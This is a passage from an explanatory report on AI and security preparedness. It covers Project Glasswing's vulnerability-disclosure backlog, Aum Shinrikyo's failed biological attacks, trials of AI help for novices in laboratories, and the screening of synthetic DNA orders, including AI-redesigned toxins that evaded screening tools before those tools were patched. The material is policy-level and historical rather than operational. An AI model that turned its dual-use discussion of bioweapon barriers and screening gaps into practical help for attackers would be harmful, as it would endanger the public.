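The one-month result also rests on few cases. In the main comparison, only eight flaws in Chinese products were exploited within three months of disclosure, against 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. Observers are slow to notice attacks on Chinese products. The first evidence typically appears 175 days after disclosure, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms' products. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

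Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes, and many of WannaCry's victims had not installed the fix that would have protected them. The study measures only the companies' own part of defence, so it provides little evidence about how safe the software is in use.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Other counts confirm that disclosures rose sharply. The 21 large software companies and projects tracked by Epoch AI (2026), many of which took part in Glasswing, disclosed about 1,550 serious flaws in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. Their highest monthly total before Mythos was about 490.

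Some of this increase may have come from spending more on the search. Earlier models could already find many flaws, and $100 million in credits pays for a lot of searching. Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less certain. Mythos Preview had modest results on curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose developers had reportedly already used several AI tools. The developers confirmed one of the five flaws it reported, and that flaw was minor.

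Skill at building exploits still helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. This saves work for the people who check reports, who are in short supply. Checking, reporting and fixing a flaw takes far longer than finding it. Someone has to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is, see whether a fix already exists, and write a report. The software's maintainers then have to design, test and release a fix.

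The effect is clearest in open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the dashboard's counts from one day in May. The first column below combines those counts with the number of suspected flaws in Anthropic's update that day.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
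|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. But new reports arrived more than six times as fast as fixes, so the backlog tripled. Anthropic says human review limits its reporting. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the suspected flaws and judged 94% of them real. If that rate holds for the rest, Anthropic's models have found tens of thousands of real flaws that the people who could fix them don't know about.

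In May, Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time was still left. Some maintainers also release fixes without announcing them, so the count is probably too low. By November, the first reason explained much less, because the 90 days had passed for all flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, 967 of the flaws would still have had no known fix after more than five months.

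Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. Several maintainers told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of worthless reports written with AI. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. Some maintainers had asked for this. It gets them the information sooner but leaves them to filter out the false alarms.

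Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. They could assign paid staff to the work and did not have to coordinate with strangers. Giving open-source maintainers more staff time would therefore probably lead to more repairs than giving them a better model for finding flaws.

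Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and objected that the public had to take Anthropic's word for the rest. Anthropic withholds details on the grounds that publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Instead, it publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the text, so that anyone can check the details against it when they come out. A match can show that Anthropic did not alter the finding after publishing the hash, but not that the finding was important.

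For *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the public records nearly five months after the launch. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Eighteen flaws had a fix before Anthropic reported them. The dashboard counted 421 fixes, but the detailed list showed only 202. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, still considers AI very useful for finding flaws. The rating gap matters most to maintainers, because overrating one flaw can delay a more urgent repair.

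### Who gets the head start

All twelve launch partners are based in the United States, and most are among the world's richest companies and could have afforded good security without help. The argument for starting with them is that their products run nearly everywhere, so one repair at Microsoft or Apple can protect more people than thousands of separate efforts by customers. Anthropic chose the organisations that joined in June for similar reasons, and estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

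This argument works well for flaws in widely shared software but is weaker for a hospital or water company, which may run old equipment and has to install each fix without interrupting service. More fixes from Microsoft mean more work for such an organisation. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that these organisations have long relied partly on attackers choosing more rewarding targets. AI attacks that take little effort would remove that protection. Access to a model is also of little use to a hospital that has nobody to run it.

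A private company also decided who would be protected. Mosk compares Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control, because it divides access to a strategic technology along political lines. The case for exclusion is that a model that finds flaws for a Chinese company could also find them for Chinese intelligence. But people in many countries use Chinese routers and cameras, and criminals hijack large numbers of these devices to attack others, so leaving flaws in the devices also puts people outside China at risk.

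Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be better placed to run this kind of work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals. But it would probably take longer to choose who gets early access, and defenders' whole head start in 2026 lasted about five months.

Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access, in which a developer lets selected defenders use a model before the public can. In 2025, they had recommended something close to Glasswing. They accept that managed access delays useful products, makes a developer's claims harder to check, and separates those who have the best AI from those who don't. Their main criticism is that Anthropic has no plan for turning access into better security where it is most needed, and neither does OpenAI, which gives a wider range of defenders access in tiers.

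They compare the head start to a lockdown during the Covid-19 pandemic, which gives people time to prepare but has to end. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than some Western ones and many elderly people did not take them. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed.

They propose a government programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Officials would first decide whom to help, starting with essential services and the software that many of them share. Developers, security companies and national laboratories would then turn the models into tools that a water company could use, and test those tools on simulated control systems. Finally, the programme would pay engineers to work inside organisations that can't afford their own.

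A small version of this exists for hospitals. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital equipment. One team is building a simulated hospital to test them. English hospitals said they had put off updates before WannaCry because they feared disrupting care and depended on equipment makers, and the scheme addresses both problems. But staff need time to learn to supervise a new tool, so it may not be able to help many hospitals within a few months. Programmes of this kind would therefore have to start before the next dangerous capability appears.

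### Reporting a capability before its release

Governments could start preparing earlier if they knew what a model could do before the public did. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with US officials, but it decided for itself which defenders to tell. A June 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities would make early reports to governments routine. It borrows from how researchers privately report software flaws so that someone can prepare a fix.

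Under this proposal, AI developers and independent researchers who found a dangerous ability in a model would report it to a coordinating office in the US government. The office would assess the reports and pass the important ones to groups of agencies, each responsible for one kind of threat. Those agencies would try to confirm the findings and prepare a response with companies and others outside government. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary. In one imagined case, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

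If such a system had existed in early 2026, the agencies responsible for hospitals or water supplies could have learned of Mythos Preview at about the same time as Apple and Google. They might have used the months before June to identify the most exposed organisations. The system would also have covered biology and other fields where no group of software companies could organise a response alone.

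The proposal lists several obstacles. Nobody has agreed on which abilities count as dangerous, so cautious companies might report everything and overwhelm the office with reports, while others might report too little for fear of legal trouble. Developers also have reasons to keep bad news about their products from the government. Each additional agency that learns of a capability early also increases the risk of a leak.

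A company can usually fix a reported software flaw, which ends the danger for everyone who installs the fix, but no single fix removes the danger from a model that can find thousands of flaws. An agency that received a report of such a capability could warn people and set priorities, but it would still depend on the same maintainers and hospital technicians to do the repairs.

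## Aum Shinrikyo and the slow spread of biological weapons

Dangerous software spreads within months because anyone can copy a working exploit. Biological weapons have spread far more slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran large programmes in the twentieth century, and much of the underlying science is public, but no terrorist group is known to have killed large numbers of people with a biological agent. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, made the most extensive known attempt. Its biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 apparently harmed nobody. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin, and about 6,000 people sought medical help.

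### A rich group's failure with biology

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. Asahara taught that the apocalypse was coming. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that this defeat seems to have persuaded Asahara that the group should bring about the apocalypse.

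Most of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. His team interviewed former Aum leaders, some of them on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about biology before, because Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons that killed people.

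Aum had money and some relevant training. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and then pursued doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, estimates in a 2014 book that Aum spent about $10 million on biological weapons over six years.

In 1990 Aum members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin near six sites, including Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace and Narita airport. Nobody fell ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. In 1993 Aum tried anthrax and then the toxin again, also without success. Bleek thinks the group most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Its anthrax was a type used in vaccines. Bleek adds that even with a dangerous strain, several other obstacles would probably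 have stopped Aum.

The group developed chemical weapons at the same time and relied on them more as the biological work failed. It killed and injured people with sarin several times. The worst was the subway attack of 20 March 1995, which killed 12 people according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* and 13 by other counts. Danzig, quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), explains that the biological work was harder because growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe.

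The way Aum organised the work also held it back. According to the main findings of Danzig's team, reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), the leaders did the key work themselves, which made it easier to keep secret but cut them off from more skilled people. Aum's strict hierarchy made the programmes easy to start and fund, but put some poor judges of them in control.

### Skills that written instructions leave out

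Danzig's "hands-on feel" is a form of tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and personal contact rather than text. The usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. In a laboratory, tacit knowledge includes being able to see that a culture is unhealthy. Scientists could put some of it into words if a colleague asked, but they can't fully describe the rest.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that information and experts are not enough to make a biological weapon. The experts also have to work together in conditions that let them learn from each other. The 2014 book with the same main title supports this with evidence from the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum programmes.

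Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, review evidence that the Americans and Soviets suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved biological weapons work to new sites or teams, because the documents did not contain everything the original teams knew. Aum had the same problem on a smaller scale after it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji because of security worries.

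Secrecy makes such losses more likely. The Soviet Union continued its programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and it limited contact between institutes to hide the work. Scientists who had developed an agent at one institute could not easily help those producing it at another. Iraq replaced professional scientists with loyal party members. By the book's figures, the Soviet programme cost about $35 billion over sixty years, yet its work on genetically engineered agents never got past an exploratory stage.

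A paper in civilian research can leave out much of the work behind an experiment. In 2012, a paper on a modified bird flu virus raised fears that terrorists could copy the experiment. The paper was eight pages long, but the team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and four years carrying it out.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, points out that the book never defines success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. The leak happened before the Soviets began large-scale tests of their anthrax weapon, which the book dates to the 1980s. An army wants a weapon that has predictable effects and spares its own troops, but a terrorist may need neither. The military record may therefore make killing many people look harder than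 it is. Aum is better evidence of that difficulty, because it didn't need precision and still failed.

### What the Japanese authorities missed

The police had several chances to stop Aum before the subway attack. In 1989 cult members murdered a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. They left an Aum badge at the scene, but the police did not solve the case for nearly six years.

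In 1993 people living near an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around it. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack, more than a year later. A test could have revealed that Aum was spraying anthrax bacteria over a residential area. Police also had evidence that Aum was making chemical weapons. According to a newspaper column that Wittes quotes, they could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

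Even limited police action disrupted Aum's weapons programme. In autumn 1990, officers arrested three leaders for buying land fraudulently. The leaders took this as a sign that a raid was coming, and the group dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know about. The biological work did not resume until 1992, more than a year later.

Police pressure also affected the timing of the subway attack. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara learned on 18 March 1995 that police were likely to raid Aum, and ordered the attack, probably to prevent the raid. Members released the sarin two days later. Danzig's team concluded that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested, so the haste may have saved lives.

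Aum's failures gave Japan about five years between the first biological attack and the subway attack. The authorities made little use of that time because they did not know about the earlier attacks. Danzig's team cautions that it would have been very hard at the time to judge Aum's intentions and abilities correctly, but testing the samples from 1993 did not require that judgement.

### Why there have been so few attacks

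After Aum's attacks and later ones, several senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) compares those predictions with what happened in the roughly 25 years since Aum was active. The predicted biological attack has not happened, and there are at least four possible reasons.

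| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence from known cases |
|---|---|---|
| The act is difficult | Most groups that try will fail, and specialists will do better | Aum failed despite its money and scientists |
| Few people want to do it | There will be few attempts, even by people with the skills | Bleek counted two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or airborne agents |
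| Fear of the consequences deters people | Some will give up their plans or choose methods that are harder to trace | Aum avoided legitimate suppliers and dismantled its facilities when it feared a raid |
| Attempts fail unnoticed | Later investigations will uncover attacks that nobody recorded | Nobody noticed Aum's attacks in 1990 |

The second attempt in Bleek's count was the anthrax letters mailed to American media and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. The US Justice Department concluded that the sender was an experienced anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, who died before any trial. If that is right, the successful attacker had the skills Aum lacked, as the first explanation predicts.

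The intent to use biological weapons is probably rare too. Philip Egert, another of the book's reviewers, argues that terrorist groups weigh cost, time and reliability. Explosives work on a chosen date, whereas a biological weapon may take years and then fail. But intent can change. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Asahara came to suspect that the Americans had exaggerated the threat to trick groups like Aum into wasting their time.

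Deterrence probably matters more for governments, which have a country to lose. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) examines why states have made no major use of biological weapons since the Second World War. Besides difficulty, it considers a taboo and the influence of nuclear weapons, neither of which would do much to restrain a group that wants to start the apocalypse. Aum still feared being caught, and apparently avoided buying bacteria from legitimate collections because investigators could have traced the purchase. This may be one reason it never had a dangerous strain.

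These explanations can all be partly true. If many groups have tried and failed unnoticed, better tools could help some similar groups succeed.

### Whether AI makes the work easier

In 2025 AI models began to outperform biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Written tests did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work, and earlier hands-on studies had at most about ten participants.

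*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial. Of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, a randomly chosen half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous biological requests off. The others had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus.

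The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. The AI group did better at growing human cells (69% to 55%), though chance could explain the gap. Its members also tended to get further through each task before failing. When the tasks were pooled, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about 0.7 to 2.6.

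So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The results therefore make a very large benefit unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

Computer-based work gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a beginner using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

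Tacit knowledge is an obvious explanation for this gap, and some of the laboratory results support it. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, more helpful than any single AI model. But 55% of the people without AI managed to grow the cells, a task that supposedly takes a mentor to learn. The AI group had particular trouble assembling DNA, partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials.

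*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) followed up on those errors by analysing the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models' advice was often wrong, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Bad advice is a less lasting obstacle than a lack of hand skills, because each new model can give better advice. A new trial with current models could test whether better advice lets more beginners finish the work.

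Researchers disagree about how much protection inexperience offers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity specialists may be relying too much on inexperience. According to a summary by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. The trial partly supports both views. Beginners learned one supposedly tacit skill without a teacher, but about 94% of all participants did not complete the core tasks.

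The trial also differs from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, which made their task easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks, whereas Aum kept trying for years. One of the trial's senior researchers notes, in an account published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), that the trial tested only help for beginners. Trials of help for experts will be harder to run.

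Aum's chief biologist was neither a beginner nor an expert in the organisms the group chose, so a trial of how much AI helps beginners is a poor guide to how much it would have helped Aum. AI might also weaken the trade-off between secrecy and skill. Aum's leaders could not consult outside specialists without risking exposure, but a group today could ask a model. If a closed model's developer blocked the group, it could wait some months for a similar open-weight model.

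Developers have become less willing to call their models safe in this respect. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make and use biological weapons. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025), who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, took this as a sign that widely available models would soon have the same ability. Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial, and the result makes Adler's prediction look early. But the trial could have missed a doubling of the odds, so it does not settle Anthropic's doubt.

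The newest tests cover more than advice for beginners. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's exploratory tests of whether the model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, invent new computational methods and run a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. In the UK, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biological software from the limited details its developers publish. If they can, keeping such software private offers less protection.

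Machines may also take over some of the hands-on laboratory work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA and run the equipment. Its users need less practical skill, but people still had to build the laboratory, prepare the materials and deal with some breakdowns. This does not show that a beginner could do dangerous work there.

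Forecasters expect a large improvement in beginners' skills to increase the risk by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a possible future trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. This makes sense if a lack of skill is only one of the things that prevent attacks.

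### Why few attacks are weak evidence of good defences

A few failed attacks are only weak evidence that the next one will fail. If three groups each had an even chance of success, all three would still fail one time in eight. Even ten independent failures would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to 26%. Aum's attacks were also not independent. If its material was harmless from the start, spraying it in six places provided little more evidence than spraying it once.

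Those failures also show almost nothing about public health defences, because nobody fell ill and there were no cases for doctors and laboratories to identify or hospitals to treat. The attacks do show that the authorities failed to notice a group spraying bacteria over a city, even though neighbours complained and officers collected samples.

Officials can get better evidence by testing defences. They can send a laboratory a harmless sample that should raise an alarm, or place a suspicious-looking order with a company that sells DNA, and see whether anyone responds.

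## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Many companies that make DNA to order check each order and the customer's identity, so that nobody can simply buy the genetic material of a dangerous virus. A few began doing this in the early 2000s. Nobody is known to have caused mass casualties with synthetic DNA, so screening is a rare example of a defence that came before the misuse. But screening was voluntary for most of that time. The US government first issued a policy with outside checks and penalties in November 2026, and it covers only people and organisations that receive federal research money.

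### How a company checks an order

A DNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, usually written as letters. A researcher who needs a gene sends its sequence of letters to a supplier, which makes and posts the molecule. If the supplier screens orders, it first runs software that compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the sequence closely resembles one of these, a specialist reviews the order and may accept it, ask the customer for more information or refuse it.

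People who develop vaccines also need sequences that produce a match, so a match is not evidence of bad intentions, and the supplier also has to judge the buyer. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent guidelines agree that suppliers should confirm every customer's identity. If an order contains a "sequence of concern", which could help someone build a dangerous agent, suppliers should also confirm that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it.

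In the formula for harm, screening mainly lowers the share of attempts that succeed. It may also lower the number of attempts, because suppliers keep records of the kind Aum Shinrikyo was apparently afraid to leave.

Suppliers have never had an agreed list of what to flag. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes repeated changes to what suppliers should flag. The US guidance of 2010 covered only organisms and toxins already controlled by law. In 2023, officials extended it to any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, a definition that several commenters on the 2022 draft had called ambiguous. A longer list also means more false alarms for specialists to review. Their time costs as much as ever while DNA keeps getting cheaper, so screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs.

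### Slow progress since 2002

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook published the first synthesis of a poliovirus from its genetic sequence alone. The virus paralysed or killed the mice they injected with it. The work surprised policymakers but not specialists, since related work went back to 1981. One of the scientists, Eckard Wimmer, said it was meant as a warning about terrorism. In 2018, a Canadian team published the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox whose genome many had thought too large and complicated to build.

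Industry responded to the first warning sooner than government did. Blue Heron Biotech, an American supplier, tested screening software after the attacks of 2001. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a tiny, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Seven suppliers formed a consortium that summer, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009, five companies founded its successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen every order and customer.

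Competition nearly weakened these standards in 2009, when two of the largest suppliers proposed a faster, cheaper check with no human review. Critics objected that it would catch fewer dangerous orders, and the companies withdrew the plan within about two months. So voluntary standards can survive some commercial pressure, at least when a few large companies dominate the market and care about their reputations.

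In December 2006, an official advisory board recommended that the US government set common standards and require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, which was easier to update and needed no new regulator. They published it in 2010. They started a review in 2018, the year of the horsepox paper, but let it lapse for about two years and did not finish revising the guidance until 2023.

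The Biden administration then adopted the board's idea of a funding condition, to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace the rules by August. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who disagreed about which rules still applied.

Almost twenty years passed between the advisory board's recommendation and a policy that lets officials verify compliance. Nobody is known to have exploited the delay to cause harm, but the same pace would be far too slow if AI removed the other obstacles to biological weapons as quickly as it has removed some obstacles to hacking.

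In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) describe political activity on screening as speeding up, with three federal actions between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. Their count includes letters, reports and bills that never became law, so it is better evidence of growing political interest than of improved protection.

### The law in late 2026

The new US policy works through research grants. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns for wider screening, describes the policy's main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious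 orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised. NIST will test both the software and the suppliers, whereas the earlier rules relied on suppliers to declare their own compliance.

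| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance since October 2024 | Nobody, as the guidance is voluntary |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Under the proposal, every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |

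The EU proposal is the broadest of the three, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. It would still apply after a change of government in one country, while a future US president could revise the American policy without Congress. Two bills before Congress would extend screening to private buyers. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to want it, because they compete with others that save the expense.

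Specialists welcomed the November policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it.

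Gronvall also regards screening as only one tool among many, because there are other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen. She would put more money into vaccines and hospitals, which help in any pandemic, whether or not someone caused it. This is a good argument for spending on remedies, which still work when a defence fails, but a weaker one against screening, which costs little by comparison and could stop an outbreak before anyone falls ill.

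Other sceptics think the need for tacit knowledge already prevents most misuse, or that university oversight makes screening mostly for show. Both arguments apply best to today's customers and are less reassuring about someone outside any university who can consult an AI model.

### Why partial coverage leaves gaps

In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) could identify screening from public information at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. The true number is probably higher, since a company may screen without saying so publicly. The figure also counts companies rather than orders, and Mehta and Hopkins report that the major suppliers commonly screened by 2024. But someone planning an attack can choose where to order, so a small company that doesn't screen can create risk out of proportion to its sales.

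Suppliers that screen orders pay the whole cost, while everyone benefits. Suppliers that don't screen can offer lower prices and faster delivery. Many suppliers have never been asked to screen. Researchers interviewed across 15 African countries said the suppliers they used did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. With 700 suppliers, 80% coverage would still leave 140 that don't screen, so another target is that a criminal should not be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

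Secrecy alone would not be enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, 90% of those recognise a dangerous one, and a criminal picks a supplier at random. The order has a 28% chance of being filled. If refusals have no consequences and the criminal tries five suppliers, the chance that at least one fills the order is 81%. If the first refusal leads to an investigation that stops the criminal, the chance stays at 28%. Reporting suspicious orders may therefore protect the public more than raising screening coverage by a few percentage points. The November policy makes reporting compulsory for certified suppliers, but suppliers outside the scheme can still refuse an order without reporting it.

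Foreign companies would have to comply with a law covering the whole US market if they wanted to sell to American buyers, who account for about 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. Total risk would fall by less than half, though, because a criminal would look for a supplier that the law didn't cover.

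### An audit that most suppliers failed

In a study released in May 2024, Kevin Esvelt of MIT and two colleagues tested whether suppliers would question orders connected with the 1918 influenza virus, which caused one of the worst pandemics on record. Of 38 suppliers, 36 filled orders that the researchers thought they should have questioned. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 tested members of the consortium, the main voluntary scheme, so membership made little difference.

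The consortium called the study misleading, saying that its members had screened the orders and customers correctly and knew that the orders were connected with well-known MIT laboratories. Zakaria and colleagues, however, describe the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. If suppliers trusted the MIT connection, the audit is weaker evidence of how they would treat a stranger. It would still show that a respectable name can be enough to resolve doubts about an order, and a criminal might falsely use such a name.

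Esvelt also founded a group that offers screening software, and he has long argued for stricter rules, so he had an interest in the result. But unlike most evidence on preparedness, the audit measured what suppliers actually did. It did not measure how likely an attack was, because a person who received the material would still have needed the skill to use it.

The consortium's defence also shows that a supplier can follow every step of the standard and still send material that it shouldn't, if the steps are too weak. Testing by NIST will be useful only if it measures whether suppliers stop realistic dangerous orders, as well as whether they follow the procedure.

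### A gap repaired before publication

AI has also made screening harder, because software that looks for resemblance to known threats can miss a protein that AI has redesigned to look unfamiliar. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that thousands of redesigned variants got past the screening tools then in use.

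The team included people from Microsoft, DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and a biosecurity organisation. *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team worked with four companies to test the software and develop updates. The companies put the updates into use, and the team ran a second test before publishing the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

Before the update, Jacob Beal, who develops one of the tools at RTX BBN Technologies, ran 10,000 AI-modified versions of a toxin through that tool. It caught almost none of them, Beal told The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Donlon reports that after the update, the tools in the second test caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from one tool and one toxin, while the 97% covers several tools and only the sequences of greatest concern.

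It is also unclear how much danger the missed 3% represents. The designs existed only on a computer, and nobody knows how many would have worked as real proteins. Any that would not have been toxic would do no harm if screening missed them. However, Zakaria and colleagues report that later tests with harder cases found large differences between the updated tools. The update fixed one weakness but did not make screening secure against AI design in general.

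Secrecy worked better here than it did for the PHP flaws, whose details leaked before a fix was ready. Relatively few companies supply screening software, so a small group could repair much of the system before outsiders learned of the problem. Customers didn't have to install anything, whereas thousands of organisations had to find time to install the WannaCry update. The update did not help suppliers that don't screen orders.

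The protein team had two advantages over Project Glasswing: a well-defined problem and a test that could show whether the repair had worked. Both efforts relied on researchers and companies to cooperate, though no law required it.

### Putting numbers on the protection

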